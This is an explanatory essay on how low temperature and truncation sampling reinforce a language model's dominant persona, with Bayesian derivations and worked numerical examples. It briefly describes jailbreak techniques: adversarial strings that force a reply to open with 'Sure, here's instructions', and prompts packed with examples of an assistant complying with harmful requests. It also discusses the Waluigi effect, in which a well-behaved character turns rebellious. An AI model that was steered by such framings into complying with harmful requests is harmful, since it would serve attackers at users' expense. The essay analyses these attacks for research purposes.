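# How sampling temperature and truncation reinforce a language model's dominant persona

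## Sampling settings and the speaker a model infers

A large language model is a neural network that takes in a sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words, punctuation marks) and computes, for every token in its vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. A separate program, the sampler, then picks one. Developers can adjust how the sampler picks through settings, of which temperature is the most familiar. The usual adjustments make the sampler favour tokens that the model already rates as likely. Most discussion of these settings concerns the trade-off between coherent and varied text, but they may also affect which character the model writes as. To predict human writing, a model has to infer what sort of person is writing, and once a text is under way, much of the evidence consists of tokens that the sampler chose.

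### One token at a time

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) represents the model as a conditional distribution P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁ … wₙ), where w₁ … wₙ is the context, or all the text so far. The sampler draws one token from this distribution, the software appends it to the context, and the process repeats until the text ends. A run is one complete generation from a given prompt.

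Sampling happens outside the network. The network outputs a probability for every possible next token, and these probabilities are the same whether the sampler then picks the most likely token or draws one at random according to those probabilities. The context doesn't record the draw either, so the text doesn't mark whether a token was chosen with a probability of 0.9 or 0.01.

A single sampled token can change the rest of a response. *Control the Temperature* (Troshin, Mohammed and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, solves a shopping problem. The model had correctly calculated that two-thirds of 30 is 20 and had begun a sentence about the price of a pair of cleats. It then gave "20" a probability of 0.68 and "30" a probability of 0.32. Choosing "20" led to the correct total of 115, while choosing "30" led to 105.

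### Temperature and truncation

Unbiased sampling draws each token with the probability the model gives it. Suppose only four tokens can follow "The view from the hill was": "clear" with probability 0.50, "good" with 0.30, "stunning" with 0.16 and "magical" with 0.04. Unbiased sampling will pick "magical" in one run out of 25 on average. Greedy decoding, at the other extreme, always takes the most likely token, argmax p(x), so every run continues with "clear".

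Temperature, written T, covers the ground between them and beyond. It raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they sum to one:

q(xᵢ) = p(xᵢ)^(1/T) / Σⱼ p(xⱼ)^(1/T)

Here p is the model's distribution and q is the one the sampler draws from. Software performs the same operation by dividing each token's logit uᵢ, the network's raw score for that token, by T before converting the scores to probabilities. This gives exp(uᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ/T), the form used in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys et al., 2019). At T = 1 the distribution is unchanged. At T = 0.5 every ratio between two probabilities is squared, so the lead of "clear" over "magical" grows from 12.5:1 to about 156:1. As T approaches zero the sampler becomes greedy, and above 1 the distribution flattens.

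Truncation works differently. It keeps a shortlist V′ of tokens, sets the probability of all others to zero, and divides what remains by its own sum:

q(x) = p(x) / Σ p(y), summing over y in V′, if x is in V′; otherwise q(x) = 0

Top-k, nucleus and min-p sampling differ only in how they choose which tokens can be sampled. Top-k keeps the k most likely tokens. *Hierarchical Neural Story Generation* (2018) used it with k = 10, on the grounds that completely random sampling can introduce very unlikely words, which damage the rest of the text because the model has not seen such mistakes in training.

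Nucleus sampling, also known as top-p, keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a threshold P. Holtzman and colleagues proposed it because the number of suitable next words ranges from one to hundreds depending on the context, so no fixed k always works. *Turning Up the Heat* (Nguyen, Baker and colleagues, 2024) proposes min-p sampling, which instead sets the cutoff relative to the most likely token. It keeps every token x with p(x) ≥ m · p_max, where p_max is the probability of the most likely token and m is usually between 0.05 and 0.1.

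Applied to the four tokens, the methods give the following probabilities.

| Sampler | clear | good | stunning | magical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased (T = 1) | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.160 | 0.040 |
| Greedy | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| T = 0.5 | 0.681 | 0.245 | 0.070 | 0.004 |
| T = 2 | 0.381 | 0.295 | 0.216 | 0.108 |
| Top-k, k = 2 | 0.625 | 0.375 | 0 | 0 |
| Nucleus, P = 0.9 | 0.521 | 0.312 | 0.167 | 0 |
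| Min-p, m = 0.1 | 0.521 | 0.312 | 0.167 | 0 |
| T = 0.5, then nucleus, P = 0.9 | 0.735 | 0.265 | 0 | 0 |

The value k = 2 is small only because the vocabulary is small. For real vocabularies, Ding, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Min-k Sampling*, took k = 20, P = 0.9 and m = 0.1 as the best settings from earlier work.

Nucleus and min-p sampling agree in the table but differ at high temperatures. Nguyen and colleagues show this with a sentence about rainbows that ends in "the dispersion of", where the model gives "light" a probability of 98.3%. At T = 3, that probability falls to 34.4%. Nucleus sampling then allows "water", "sunshine" and "moisture", while min-p allows only "light" and "sunlight".

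Temperature and truncation are often used together, and an implementation that applies temperature first changes which tokens truncation keeps. In the last row of the table, where T = 0.5, "clear" and "good" together hold 0.926 of the probability. This already exceeds the threshold of 0.9, so truncation drops "stunning", although the same threshold kept it at T = 1. Ding and colleagues criticise nucleus and min-p sampling for this dependence on temperature, chiefly because high temperatures let noise in. At low temperatures, the same dependence makes truncation remove more tokens.

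Holtzman and colleagues found that unbiased sampling from GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, tended to drift into incoherence. They blamed an "unreliable tail" of tens of thousands of tokens, each improbable but together holding more probability than they should. People truncate to remove this tail, so any effect on the speaker is a side effect. Low temperature and truncation are both forms of sharpening, which moves probability from less likely to more likely options. Training can also sharpen a model's distribution.

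Fewer users now control the sampler than a few years ago. Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* strongly recommended leaving the temperature at its default of 1.0. For Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, Google's interface ignores temperature, top-p and top-k, and future models will return an error if a request includes them. Anthropic tells developers to omit all three for Claude Fable 5.2. Providers choose the settings on these services, but anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own machines can still set them freely, and the common software for doing so includes every method in the table.

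### Text as a mixture of speakers

A base model, meaning one that developers have trained only to predict text, has learned from novels, news reports, forum threads and much else. Who is writing makes a large difference to what comes next, so good prediction calls for some estimate of the writer. Call a kind of speaker whose way of writing the model can continue a persona, or a character. If the model is uncertain which persona k it is dealing with, its forecast for the next token x is a weighted average:

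p(x) = Σₖ wₖ pₖ(x)

The term pₖ(x) is the probability that persona k would write x at this point. The weights wₖ sum to one and state how probable each persona is, given the text so far. Together they make up the speaker belief, and the persona with the largest weight is the dominant persona. When a new token x arrives, Bayes' rule gives the new weights:

wₖ(new) = wₖ pₖ(x) / p(x)

A persona gains weight if it was more likely than the average to write that token, and loses weight if it was less likely.

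The four-token distribution above is such a mixture, in which the candidates are a news reporter with weight 0.7 and a travel blogger with weight 0.3.

| Token | Reporter | Blogger | Mixture | Reporter's weight afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| clear | 0.62 | 0.22 | 0.50 | 0.868 |
| good | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.700 |
| stunning | 0.07 | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.306 |
| magical | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.175 |

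"Good" doesn't change the speaker belief, because both personas use it equally often. The other three are marker tokens, which one persona uses much more often than the other, so each one shifts the belief. A single "stunning" lowers the reporter's probability from 0.7 to 0.7 × 0.07 / 0.16, or about 0.31, which makes the blogger dominant.

Top-k sampling with k = 2 removes both "stunning" and "magical", and so does combining T = 0.5 with a nucleus of 0.9. One of the two remaining tokens favours the reporter and the other is neutral. After this word, the reporter's weight can rise or stay the same, but it cannot fall, even though the model gave the blogger a three in ten chance. The model then predicts the next token from the new weights. These shifts accumulate over many tokens, at a rate that depends on how much the sampler sharpens the distribution and how differently the personas write.

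"Stunning" is the blogger's most likely word, and it ranks third in the mixture only because the blogger is the less probable speaker. The sampler cannot distinguish it from a bad word in the tail, because it receives only p(x), not the weights or the separate pₖ(x). Troshin and colleagues describe a related problem in arithmetic, where the shape of a distribution does not reveal whether the spread comes from several acceptable continuations or from uncertainty about which one is correct. Uncertainty about the speaker also spreads the distribution, and it cannot be identified from the shape either.

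The form of Bayes' rule above also assumes that one of the personas wrote the tokens. This is roughly true of human text, where the writer knows who they are from the first word and only the reader is uncertain, so a predictor does better the faster it narrows down the author. Sampled text has no such author, because the model only predicts probabilities for the next token and a program picks one. If the model treats the sampled tokens as it would human ones, its probability distribution over speakers will still narrow around whatever those tokens happen to suggest. A model trained on a lot of machine-written text might detect that a passage looks sampled, which could weaken the inference. How much real models update in this way is an empirical question.

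*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) gives a formal basis for the idea that language models infer hidden properties of a text. Xie and colleagues wanted to explain why a model that sees "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and then "Marie Curie was" will continue with "Polish", although nobody trained it to learn from examples. They assume that each training document comes from a latent concept, such as the format of short biographies, which governs how its tokens follow one another. A model that fits such data exactly must predict by averaging over concepts, weighting each by its probability given the prompt. They prove that with enough examples the weight concentrates on the right concept, provided that it differs enough from the other concepts to outweigh the mismatch between the prompt's format and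 that of the training documents. They also trained small networks on synthetic data of this kind, and these learned from examples in the prompt. A persona is one sort of latent concept, so the mixture of speakers is a special case. But the proof assumes that a fixed concept generated the prompt, so it does not cover a model reading back its own sharpened output.

### Nothing is settled until it is in the text

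Shanahan and colleagues illustrate the mixture with the game of twenty questions. A user asks a chatbot to think of an object without naming it, then tries to guess it from yes-or-no answers. The chatbot need not have picked an object at the start, as a human player would. Each answer only has to fit the earlier ones, and each rules out some objects while leaving others possible. If the user gives up and asks for the object, the chatbot names one that fits. If the user then regenerates that reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that fits just as well, which could not happen if it had already settled on one. Shanahan and colleagues apply the same point to characters, saying that a chatbot maintains a set of possible roles and narrows it as the conversation goes on.

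They add two qualifications. First, the chatbot could commit to an object by writing it down in a hidden monologue before the game starts, but that commitment would still be in the text and would itself have been sampled. Second, they use the mixture to describe behaviour and take no position on whether a network represents the candidate characters internally. The test does, however, depend on the sampler. With greedy decoding, every regeneration would name the same object, so the user would see what looks like a firm choice even though the model's predictions were as spread out as before.

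Shanahan and colleagues had base models in mind. Commercial assistants are post-trained models, which developers have trained further to act as a helpful assistant. According to *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), published by Anthropic, pre-training gives a model a distribution over personas, and post-training supplies evidence about one character, the Assistant. Hypotheses about the Assistant that predict the responses in the training examples gain weight, and those that predict something else lose it. The result is still a distribution over Assistant personas rather than a single fixed one, so chance and the content of the conversation continue to affect which version of the Assistant appears in a given run.

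Some of their evidence shows how much a narrow habit of wording can imply about a speaker. In one experiment they cite, researchers trained a model to use archaic names for birds, and the model could then answer unrelated questions as if it were living in the nineteenth century, for instance by saying that the United States has 38 states. That inference happens during training, not within a single run, but Marks and colleagues apply the same reasoning to context. They suggest that a prompt filled with examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests works because it is overwhelming evidence that this Assistant complies with everything. They say they are unsure how complete their account is. If it is broadly right, post-training narrows the range of characters the sampler can draw from, presumably by a lot compared with a base model, but still leaves more than one.

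### The thesis and its three claims

Sharpening makes the tokens that mark less probable personas too rare in the sampled text, but the model still treats this text as ordinary evidence about who is writing. Compared with unbiased sampling, the text therefore settles on one persona sooner, and more often on the one that was most probable at the start.

Reinforcing a persona can mean making it more common, making it take over sooner, or making it more exaggerated, and each claim needs separate evidence. Amplification is the amount by which a persona's share of sampled texts exceeds its probability under the model. If the model assigns the reporter a probability of 70% and 90% of sampled texts are the reporter's, the amplification is 20 percentage points. Speed is measured by the number of tokens before lock-in, the state in which one persona holds nearly all the speaker belief and the model's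 own further text does not dislodge it. A sampler could hasten lock-in without any amplification, for example between two equally probable personas whose habits mirror each other. Sharpened sampling also exaggerates the reporter's style by overusing "clear", but the probabilities pₖ(x) that define the reporter stay fixed. A character can grow more extreme as the text goes on only if the model also infers from the text how strong the character's traits are.

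## The feedback argument worked through with numbers

The argument that sharpening favours the dominant persona has four premises:

1. The model's prediction mixes the personas that could be writing, each in proportion to its weight in the speaker belief.
2. The sampler prefers tokens that are probable in this mixture.
3. The dominant persona writes those tokens more often than the other personas do.
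4. After each token, the model updates the speaker belief as if the speaker had chosen that token, and makes no allowance for the sampler.

Sampling and prediction form a loop. A sampled token tends to add weight to the persona that already had the most, which moves the next prediction towards that persona. The sampler then sharpens that prediction too.

### Where the premises can fail

Low temperature and truncation favour probable tokens by construction, but this is the only step in the argument that is guaranteed. The most probable tokens are usually typical of the dominant persona, because that persona makes up most of the mixture. This fails when a less probable persona puts so much of its probability on one token that the token becomes the most probable overall.

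The mixture and the updating are claims about trained networks. *The Waluigi Effect Mega Post*, an essay on the AI safety research website Alignment Forum, gives a formula for the mixture and describes the updating as "roughly-bayesian". But Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, found clear departures from Bayesian behaviour in several models.

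Under the updating premise, the model makes a specific mistake, which *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates with two boxes. One box holds a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows which box has the prize and always opens that one. A model learns from records of which box the expert opened and what was inside, but the records don't include what the expert knew beforehand. When the model has to choose for itself, it doesn't know where the prize is, so it picks each box with probability 1/2. It then treats its own random pick as if it were the expert's informed one. Because the opened box contained the prize in every record, the model predicts with certainty that it will find the prize, although the correct probability is still 1/2.

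The proposed remedy is to treat the model's own outputs as interventions, which carry no information about hidden causes, and to treat only outside observations as evidence. Doing this with personas would break the feedback loop, because sampled words would never change the speaker belief. Sharpening could then change the wording but not the speaker. But the text would be incoherent, because a model that began with a reporter at 0.7 and a blogger at 0.3 would keep mixing them in that ratio at every word. A model can stay in character because it reads its own output as evidence. With the boxes, this leads to a false belief about something outside the text, but here there is no real author for the model to be wrong about. With unbiased sampling, mistaking outputs for evidence also doesn't distort the balance between personas.

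A model could in principle allow for its sampler's settings if they were part of its input, but they are not. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025) describes a test in which Gemini Pro 1.0, an early Google model, had to estimate its own temperature using only the text it had already produced. When asked directly, it replied that it had no specific sampling temperature.

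Marks and colleagues give an example in which the speaker plainly didn't choose the words. Attackers can search for a string of characters that makes an assistant's reply open with something like "Sure, here's instructions". They say the model then infers from this opening that the Assistant is complying and continues accordingly.

### Unbiased sampling preserves the average

Suppose that persona A has weight w_A and that the sampler draws token x with probability q(x). Bayes' rule changes A's weight to w_A p_A(x) / p(x), so A's expected weight after the draw is

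E[w_A(new)] = Σₓ q(x) · w_A p_A(x) / p(x)

Unbiased sampling sets q(x) = p(x), and the two cancel:

E[w_A(new)] = w_A Σₓ p_A(x) = w_A

The last step holds because A's probabilities sum to one. In the example of the view from the hill, "clear" raises the reporter's weight from 0.7 to 0.868 in half of all draws, "good" leaves it unchanged, and "stunning" and "magical" lower it to 0.306 and 0.175 in the remaining fifth. The average over all draws is exactly 0.7. The same calculation applies to every later token, so A's expected weight stays at its starting value however long the text gets.

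Mathematicians call a quantity with this property a martingale. *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, an essay on probability, presents the property as a general law of reasoning. Before you see the evidence, your expected future belief must equal your present one. Falck and colleagues apply the same requirement to text generation. In their example, a model is given the results of the first 50 patients in a drug trial and generates results for the other 50. Averaged over many such runs, its prediction for a given patient should be the same as before it generated any results. If the average changes, the generated results have shifted the prediction without adding any new data.

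Individual runs settle on one persona even though the average weight stays constant. A's weight is a martingale bounded between 0 and 1, so by a theorem of Joseph Doob it converges in almost every run. It can't converge to a value between 0 and 1 while the personas keep writing differently, because the next marker token would move it again. Almost every run therefore ends with A's weight at 0 or 1, and for the average to remain w_A, a share w_A of the runs must end at 1. Unbiased sampling thus produces lock-in but no amplification.

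The same result follows from the probability of a whole text. Multiplying the model's successive predictions together gives

P(x₁ … xₙ) = Σₖ wₖ Pₖ(x₁ … xₙ)

where Pₖ is the probability that persona k would write the entire text. This is also the distribution that results from drawing one persona at the start, with probability wₖ, and letting it write everything. Ye and Namkoong (2024), in *Exchangeable Sequence Models Quantify Uncertainty Over Latent Concepts*, make this point about sequences whose order doesn't matter, crediting the statistician Bruno de Finetti. Generating forward from such a model amounts to drawing one hidden source, and over many runs the sources appear as often as the model's prior says they should. For personas, order can matter as much as it likes, because the derivation uses only Bayes' rule.

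This result settled a dispute about *The Waluigi Effect Mega Post*. The essay argued that a chatbot playing a well-behaved character, a "luigi", must eventually turn into its rebellious opposite, a "waluigi". A waluigi can behave well for a while, but a single bad line permanently rules out the luigi, so a long enough conversation seemed certain to end with a waluigi. Commenters answered with an example in which the luigi always writes A, the waluigi writes A or B with equal probability, and each starts at 50%. Each A doubles the odds in favour of the luigi, so the chance of a B keeps falling, and the probability of ever seeing one levels off at 50%. The essay's author conceded that the commenters were probably right about the mathematics.

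The commenters also noted a gap in their own proof, because a model can read only a limited amount of text at once. When early tokens drop out of this context window, the model loses the evidence they carried. If the window holds ten tokens, the waluigi's weight never falls below 1/1,025 and the chance of a B never falls below 1 in 2,050 per token, so a B is certain to appear eventually. If the window holds a thousand tokens and the model uses all of them, the chance per token is less than 1 in 10³⁰⁰, and the proof holds for any text that anyone will generate.

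### What happens under any other sampler

When q differs from p, the cancellation fails. To see which way the expected weight then moves, define two ratios for each token. The sampler's reweighting, g(x) = q(x) / p(x), is above 1 for tokens that the sampler favours. A's likelihood ratio, r(x) = p_A(x) / p(x), is above 1 for tokens that A writes more often than the mixture does. Under the model's own distribution p, both average exactly 1. The expected weight is w_A times the average of their product, and the average of a product exceeds the product of the averages by the covariance. Hence

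E[w_A(new)] = w_A · [1 + Cov(g, r)]

with the covariance taken under p. Persona A gains when the sampler favours the tokens that A writes more than average, and loses when it favours the others. The changes across all personas sum to zero, so whatever A gains, the rest lose.

In the hill example, sampling one word at T = 0.5 raises the reporter's expected weight from 0.700 to 0.785. At T = 2, the sampler picks unlikely tokens more often than at T = 1, so the covariance is negative and the expected weight falls from 0.700 to 0.623.

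For truncation the formula becomes simpler. Every token on the shortlist V′ is scaled up by the same factor, 1 / p(V′), where p(V′) is the shortlist's total probability. This gives

E[w_A(new)] = w_A · p_A(V′) / p(V′)

where p_A(V′) is the probability that A would write some token on the shortlist. A persona gains if the cut spares more of its writing than of the average persona's. Top-k with k = 2 keeps "clear" and "good", which make up 92% of the reporter's choices, 52% of the blogger's and 80% of the mixture. The reporter's expected weight rises to 0.7 × 0.92 / 0.80 = 0.805, and the blogger's falls to 0.3 × 0.52 / 0.80 = 0.195.

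For temperatures just below 1, the change in A's weight is approximately

w_A · (1/T − 1) · [Σₓ p_A(x) ln p(x) − Σₓ p(x) ln p(x)]

The bracket is positive when the model assigns A's tokens a higher log-probability, on average, than tokens drawn from the mixture. This is the exact condition for the third premise to hold, at least for mild sharpening. It does not directly indicate which persona has the largest weight.

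These formulas involve two kinds of probability that are easy to confuse. *Remarks 1–18 on GPT (compressed)*, a set of notes on the dynamics of text generation, distinguishes our beliefs about what the whole system will write from the model's probabilities for the source of the text. With unbiased sampling and a Bayesian model, the two agree, so a model that assigns a persona 60% probability will produce that persona in 60% of runs. Sharpening changes how often each persona appears but not the model's own probabilities, and amplification measures the resulting gap between the two.

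### Example 1: two personas with opposite habits

Persona A starts with weight 0.6 and persona B with 0.4. The vocabulary has two tokens, x and y. At every step, A writes x with probability 0.8 and y with probability 0.2, while B does the reverse.

Each x multiplies the odds of A against B by 0.8 / 0.2 = 4, and each y divides them by 4. The order of the tokens makes no difference to the odds, which depend only on n, the number of x's minus the number of y's:

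odds of A = 1.5 × 4ⁿ

If A's weight is w, the model gives x a probability of 0.8w + 0.2(1 − w) = 0.2 + 0.6w. The sampler then sharpens this probability.

| n | A's weight | Probability of x at T = 1 | Probability of x at T = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.086 | 0.251 | 0.101 |
| −1 | 0.273 | 0.364 | 0.246 |
| 0 | 0.600 | 0.560 | 0.618 |
| 1 | 0.857 | 0.714 | 0.862 |
| 2 | 0.960 | 0.776 | 0.923 |

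A run is a walk up and down this table that eventually leaves at one end and doesn't come back. Let h(n) be the probability that A wins from position n. It must equal the average of its values at the two neighbouring positions, weighted by the probability of moving to each. Rearranging that condition shows how the gap dₙ = h(n+1) − h(n) changes from one position to the next:

dₙ = dₙ₋₁ × (p(y) / p(x))^(1/T)

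with p(x) and p(y) taken at position n. All the gaps together sum to one, because h rises from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top. A's chance from the start is therefore the share of the total that lies below n = 0.

At T = 0.5, if the first gap below the start is set to 1, the gaps going down are 1, 0.327, 0.037 and 0.003, and the gaps going up are 0.617, 0.099, 0.008 and 0.001. Including the tiny remaining terms, the lower gaps sum to 1.366 and the upper ones to 0.725, so A wins with probability 1.366 / (1.366 + 0.725) = 0.653. At T = 1, the same calculation gives 1.833 / (1.833 + 1.222) = 0.600, which matches the martingale result.

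Two quantities measure the speed of lock-in. The first is the average number of tokens before either persona holds at least 99% of the speaker belief, which happens here when n reaches 4 or −4. The second is the average evidence each token adds once a persona is well ahead, usually expressed in nats (one nat multiplies the odds by e, about 2.72). When A dominates, p(x) is close to 0.8. An x adds ln 4 = 1.39 nats in A's favour and a y subtracts the same amount, so the average gain per token is [q(x) − q(y)] × 1.39. At T = 0.5, q(x) is 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04) = 0.941, which gives 0.882 × 1.39 = 1.22 nats.

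| Temperature | Runs that A wins | Mean tokens to 99% | Nats per token once A dominates | Share of x once A dominates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0% | 6.6 | 0.83 | 80.0% |
| 0.7 | 62.5% | 5.5 | 1.05 | 87.9% |
| 0.5 | 65.3% | 4.8 | 1.22 | 94.1% |
| 0.25 | 73.9% | 4.1 | 1.38 | 99.6% |
| Greedy | 100% | 4.0 | 1.39 | 100% |

At moderate temperatures, lowering T affects how quickly a run settles more than which persona wins. Going from T = 1 to T = 0.5 raises the evidence per token by 47% and cuts the number of tokens needed to reach 99% by about a quarter, but A wins only five more runs in every hundred. Below T = 0.25, lowering T mainly affects which persona wins. Speed is already near its maximum, because no token can carry more than 1.39 nats of evidence, while A's share of runs still rises from 74% to 100%.

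### Why the winner changes so little

Sharpening can change which persona dominates only while neither is far ahead, and its effect at that stage is small. On the first token, the mixture is 56% to 44%, and T = 0.5 changes this only to 62% to 38%. By the time the distribution is uneven enough for sharpening to change it much, one persona is usually already dominant.

The sampler also reinforces whichever persona is ahead, even if it isn't A, and a single y puts B ahead. After an initial y, A still recovers in 27% of runs at T = 1 but in only 18% at T = 0.5. After an initial x, A wins 86% of runs at T = 1 and 95% at T = 0.5. The lower temperature mostly makes the first token or two more decisive, and A's original lead gives it only a modest advantage in those tokens.

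Karan and Du (2025) prove in *Reasoning with Sampling* that ordinary low-temperature sampling differs from sharpening the probabilities of whole texts, which means drawing each complete text in proportion to its probability raised to the power 1/T. Sharpening whole texts would give the dominant persona a larger share. In this example, both personas' texts would be sharpened equally, so only the starting weights would make a difference. Squaring those weights gives 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.16), or 69%, and raising them to the fourth power gives 84%.

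In their illustration, texts are two tokens long, and the possible texts ab, ba and bb have probabilities in the ratio 40 : 25 : 25. Squaring the probabilities of whole texts gives those starting with a a weight of 40² = 1,600 and those starting with b a weight of 25² + 25² = 1,250, so a is the more likely first token. A token-by-token sampler at T = 0.5 adds up the continuations before squaring. This gives a a weight of 40² = 1,600 and b a weight of 50² = 2,500, so b is more likely, although the single most probable text begins with a. The sampler doesn't account for how sharpening will affect later tokens. In Example 1, A therefore wins 65% of runs instead of 69% at T = 0.5, and 74% instead of 84% at T = 0.25.

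Real writers rarely differ by a factor of four on every token. Suppose instead that A writes x 55% of the time and B 45%. A then wins about 65% of runs at T = 0.5 and 71% at T = 0.25, close to the earlier figures, because lock-in takes many more tokens but each one moves the odds less. The effect on speed is larger than before. Evidence in A's favour doubles from 0.020 nats per token at T = 1 to 0.040 at T = 0.5, compared with a rise of 47% when the markers were strong. So temperature affects speed more than it affects how often A wins, even when the markers are weak.

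The absolute speeds are less certain, because the calculation assumes that a model gives every token's evidence full weight. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct up to 128 examples of answers that fitted a given personality, such as a narcissist's, and measured how likely it was to answer the next question in character. As in the calculation above, the log odds were well described as a starting value plus accumulated evidence. But the evidence grew in proportion to N^(1−α), where N is the number of examples and α is above zero, so later examples added less than earlier ones. If the tokens of a model's own text behave the same way, lock-in takes longer than the table shows, though they could behave differently from the question-and-answer pairs tested in the prompt.

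Weaker updating would also break the martingale result. Suppose each token in Example 1 multiplied or divided the odds by 2 instead of 4. After one unbiased draw, A's expected weight would be 0.56 × 0.75 + 0.44 × 0.429 = 0.609. There would be some drift towards the leader even at T = 1, so the 60% baseline would no longer be exact.

### More typical of A than A's own writing

Once A dominates, sampling at T = 0.5 produces x 94% of the time, although A's own distribution gives x a probability of only 80%, because the sampler draws from a sharpened version of that distribution. A hundred sampled tokens therefore contain about 6 y's, compared with about 20 under A's original distribution.

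The sampled text is therefore stronger evidence for A than A's own writing, with about 122 nats in A's favour per hundred tokens compared with about 83. A model with only these two personas can't detect that x has become too frequent, because each additional x raises the probability of A relative to B.

This result does not depend on uncertainty about the speaker. If the prompt had named A as the author, A's weight would have been 1 from the first token, and the share of x would still be 94%.

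When there are more than two possible tokens, lowering the temperature exaggerates some habits and suppresses others. At this point in the sentence, the reporter from the hill example writes "clear" 62% of the time, "good" 30% and "stunning" 7%. At T = 0.5, these become 80%, 19% and 1%. The reporter's main habit grows stronger and its occasional flourish almost disappears. A persona recognisable mainly by things it seldom says would therefore become less distinctive.

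### Example 2: a rare persona with a rare word

In the second example, a persona R starts with a weight of only 0.05. It writes a marker token m, such as a slang word or an unusual spelling, with probability 0.8 and a common token c with probability 0.2. All the other personas always write c.

At the first token, m has a probability of 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.04 and c has 0.96. If the sampler draws m, R's weight rises to 1, because only R can produce m. If it draws c, R's weight falls to 0.05 × 0.2 / 0.96, or about 0.0104. R's odds go from 1:19 to 1:95, because c is five times as likely under the other personas as under R. Each further c divides the odds by five again.

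With unbiased sampling, the marker appears at the first token in 4% of runs, at the second in 0.8%, at the third in 0.16%, and so on. These add up to 0.04 / (1 − 0.2) = 5%, which is R's starting weight, as the martingale result implies.

At T = 0.7, the first token is m with probability 0.04^(1/0.7) / [0.04^(1/0.7) + 0.96^(1/0.7)], or 1.06%. If the first token is c, R's weight falls and m becomes rarer. The rarer m is, the larger the factor by which this temperature reduces its probability, so the second token adds only 0.11% and the third 0.01%, for a total of about 1.2%.

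| Sampler | Runs in which R ever appears |
|---|---|
| Unbiased (T = 1) | 5.0% |
| Top-k, k = 2 | 5.0% |
| Nucleus, P = 0.97 | 4.0% |
| T = 0.7 | 1.2% |
| T = 0.5 | 0.18% |
| Nucleus, P = 0.95 | never |
| Min-p, m = 0.05 or 0.1 | never |
| Greedy | never |

Nucleus sampling with P = 0.95 never draws the marker m, because the common token c already holds 0.96 of the probability. Raising P to 0.97 makes m available again, but only for the first token. After a single c, the probability of c rises to 0.992, so the shortlist contains only c and R can no longer appear. Min-p excludes m from the start at both settings, since m is only about 4.2% as probable as c.

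Top-k with k = 2 changes nothing here, because only two tokens have any probability. In the hill example, the same setting removed both of the blogger's markers because they ranked third and fourth. Which persona loses tokens to truncation therefore depends on the method as well as the threshold.

Lowering the temperature makes R rarer, while a low enough nucleus threshold excludes it entirely. At T = 0.7, R appears in about 12 of every thousand texts instead of 50. With P = 0.95, R never appears, even though the model gives it a 5% probability. This difference looks minor if we measure only amplification, because the other personas' combined share rises from 95% to 98.8% with the lower temperature and to 100% with truncation.

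### Silence as evidence

R loses weight in this example only because its word doesn't appear. *Conservation of Expected Evidence* explains why a Bayesian reasoner must treat this absence as evidence. If seeing m would raise R's weight, not seeing it must lower that weight, because the expected weight after the update has to equal the weight before it. The inference is sound under unbiased sampling, where R accounts for about 1% of the runs that begin with c, matching its updated weight.

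Under a nucleus threshold of 0.95, the absence of R's token is not evidence against R, because the sampler would have produced c whatever probability the model gave R. A reader who knew the setting would leave the odds of R at 1:19. The model doesn't have that information, so it divides the odds by five at each token, reaching 1:2,375 after three tokens and about 1 in 186 million after ten. The essay on expected evidence describes a similar failure in the witch trials, where an accused woman's fleeing and her staying were both taken as proof of guilt. R is in the same position, since the only token the sampler can draw counts against it.

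The speed of these updates doesn't depend on the sampler. In any run without the marker, R's odds go from 1:19 to 1:95 to 1:475, whether the temperature is 1 or 0.5. Sharpening only increases the number of runs that take this path. This differs from Example 1, where a moderate temperature changed the pace more than the result. Sharpening also doesn't exaggerate the winning side here, because the other personas already write only c.

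The effect also outlasts the setting that caused it. If someone generates ten tokens with P = 0.95 and then switches to unbiased sampling, the marker's probability at the next token is still only about 4 in a billion, because the context now contains ten tokens without it. A user could bring R back by typing the marker, since no other persona would have written it, but the model will almost certainly not generate it on its own.

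## When the most predictable speaker beats the most probable one

The feedback argument assumes that the most probable tokens belong to the dominant persona, which isn't always true. Suppose persona A, an essayist, has weight 0.6 and is equally likely to open with any of ten words, while persona B, a writer of form letters, has weight 0.4 and always opens with "Dear", which A never uses.

The mixture gives z a probability of 0.4 × 1 = 0.40 and each of A's words a probability of 0.6 / 10 = 0.06, so the most probable token belongs to B, the less probable persona. Because the two personas share no words, the first word identifies the speaker, and B's share of runs is the probability that the sampler draws z.

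At T = 0.5 the sampler squares these probabilities. The squares are 0.16 for z and 0.0036 for each of A's ten words, or 0.036 in total for A, so B's share of runs is 0.16 / 0.196 = 82%. Top-k with k = 5 keeps z and four of A's words, so B's share is 0.40 / 0.64 = 62.5%. Nucleus sampling with P = 0.9 has to keep nine of A's words to reach its threshold, so B's share is 0.40 / 0.94 = 43%. Greedy decoding always picks z.

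The last column of the table repeats the calculation for an A that picks evenly from a hundred words.

| Sampler | B's share, A has 10 words | B's share, A has 100 words |
|---|---|---|
| Unbiased (T = 1) | 40% | 40% |
| T = 0.7 | 60% | 80% |
| T = 0.5 | 82% | 98% |
| Top-k, k = 5 | 62.5% | 94% |
| Top-k, k = 20 | 40% | 78% |
| Nucleus, P = 0.9 | 43% | 44% |
| Min-p, m = 0.1 | 40% | 100% |
| Greedy | 100% | 100% |

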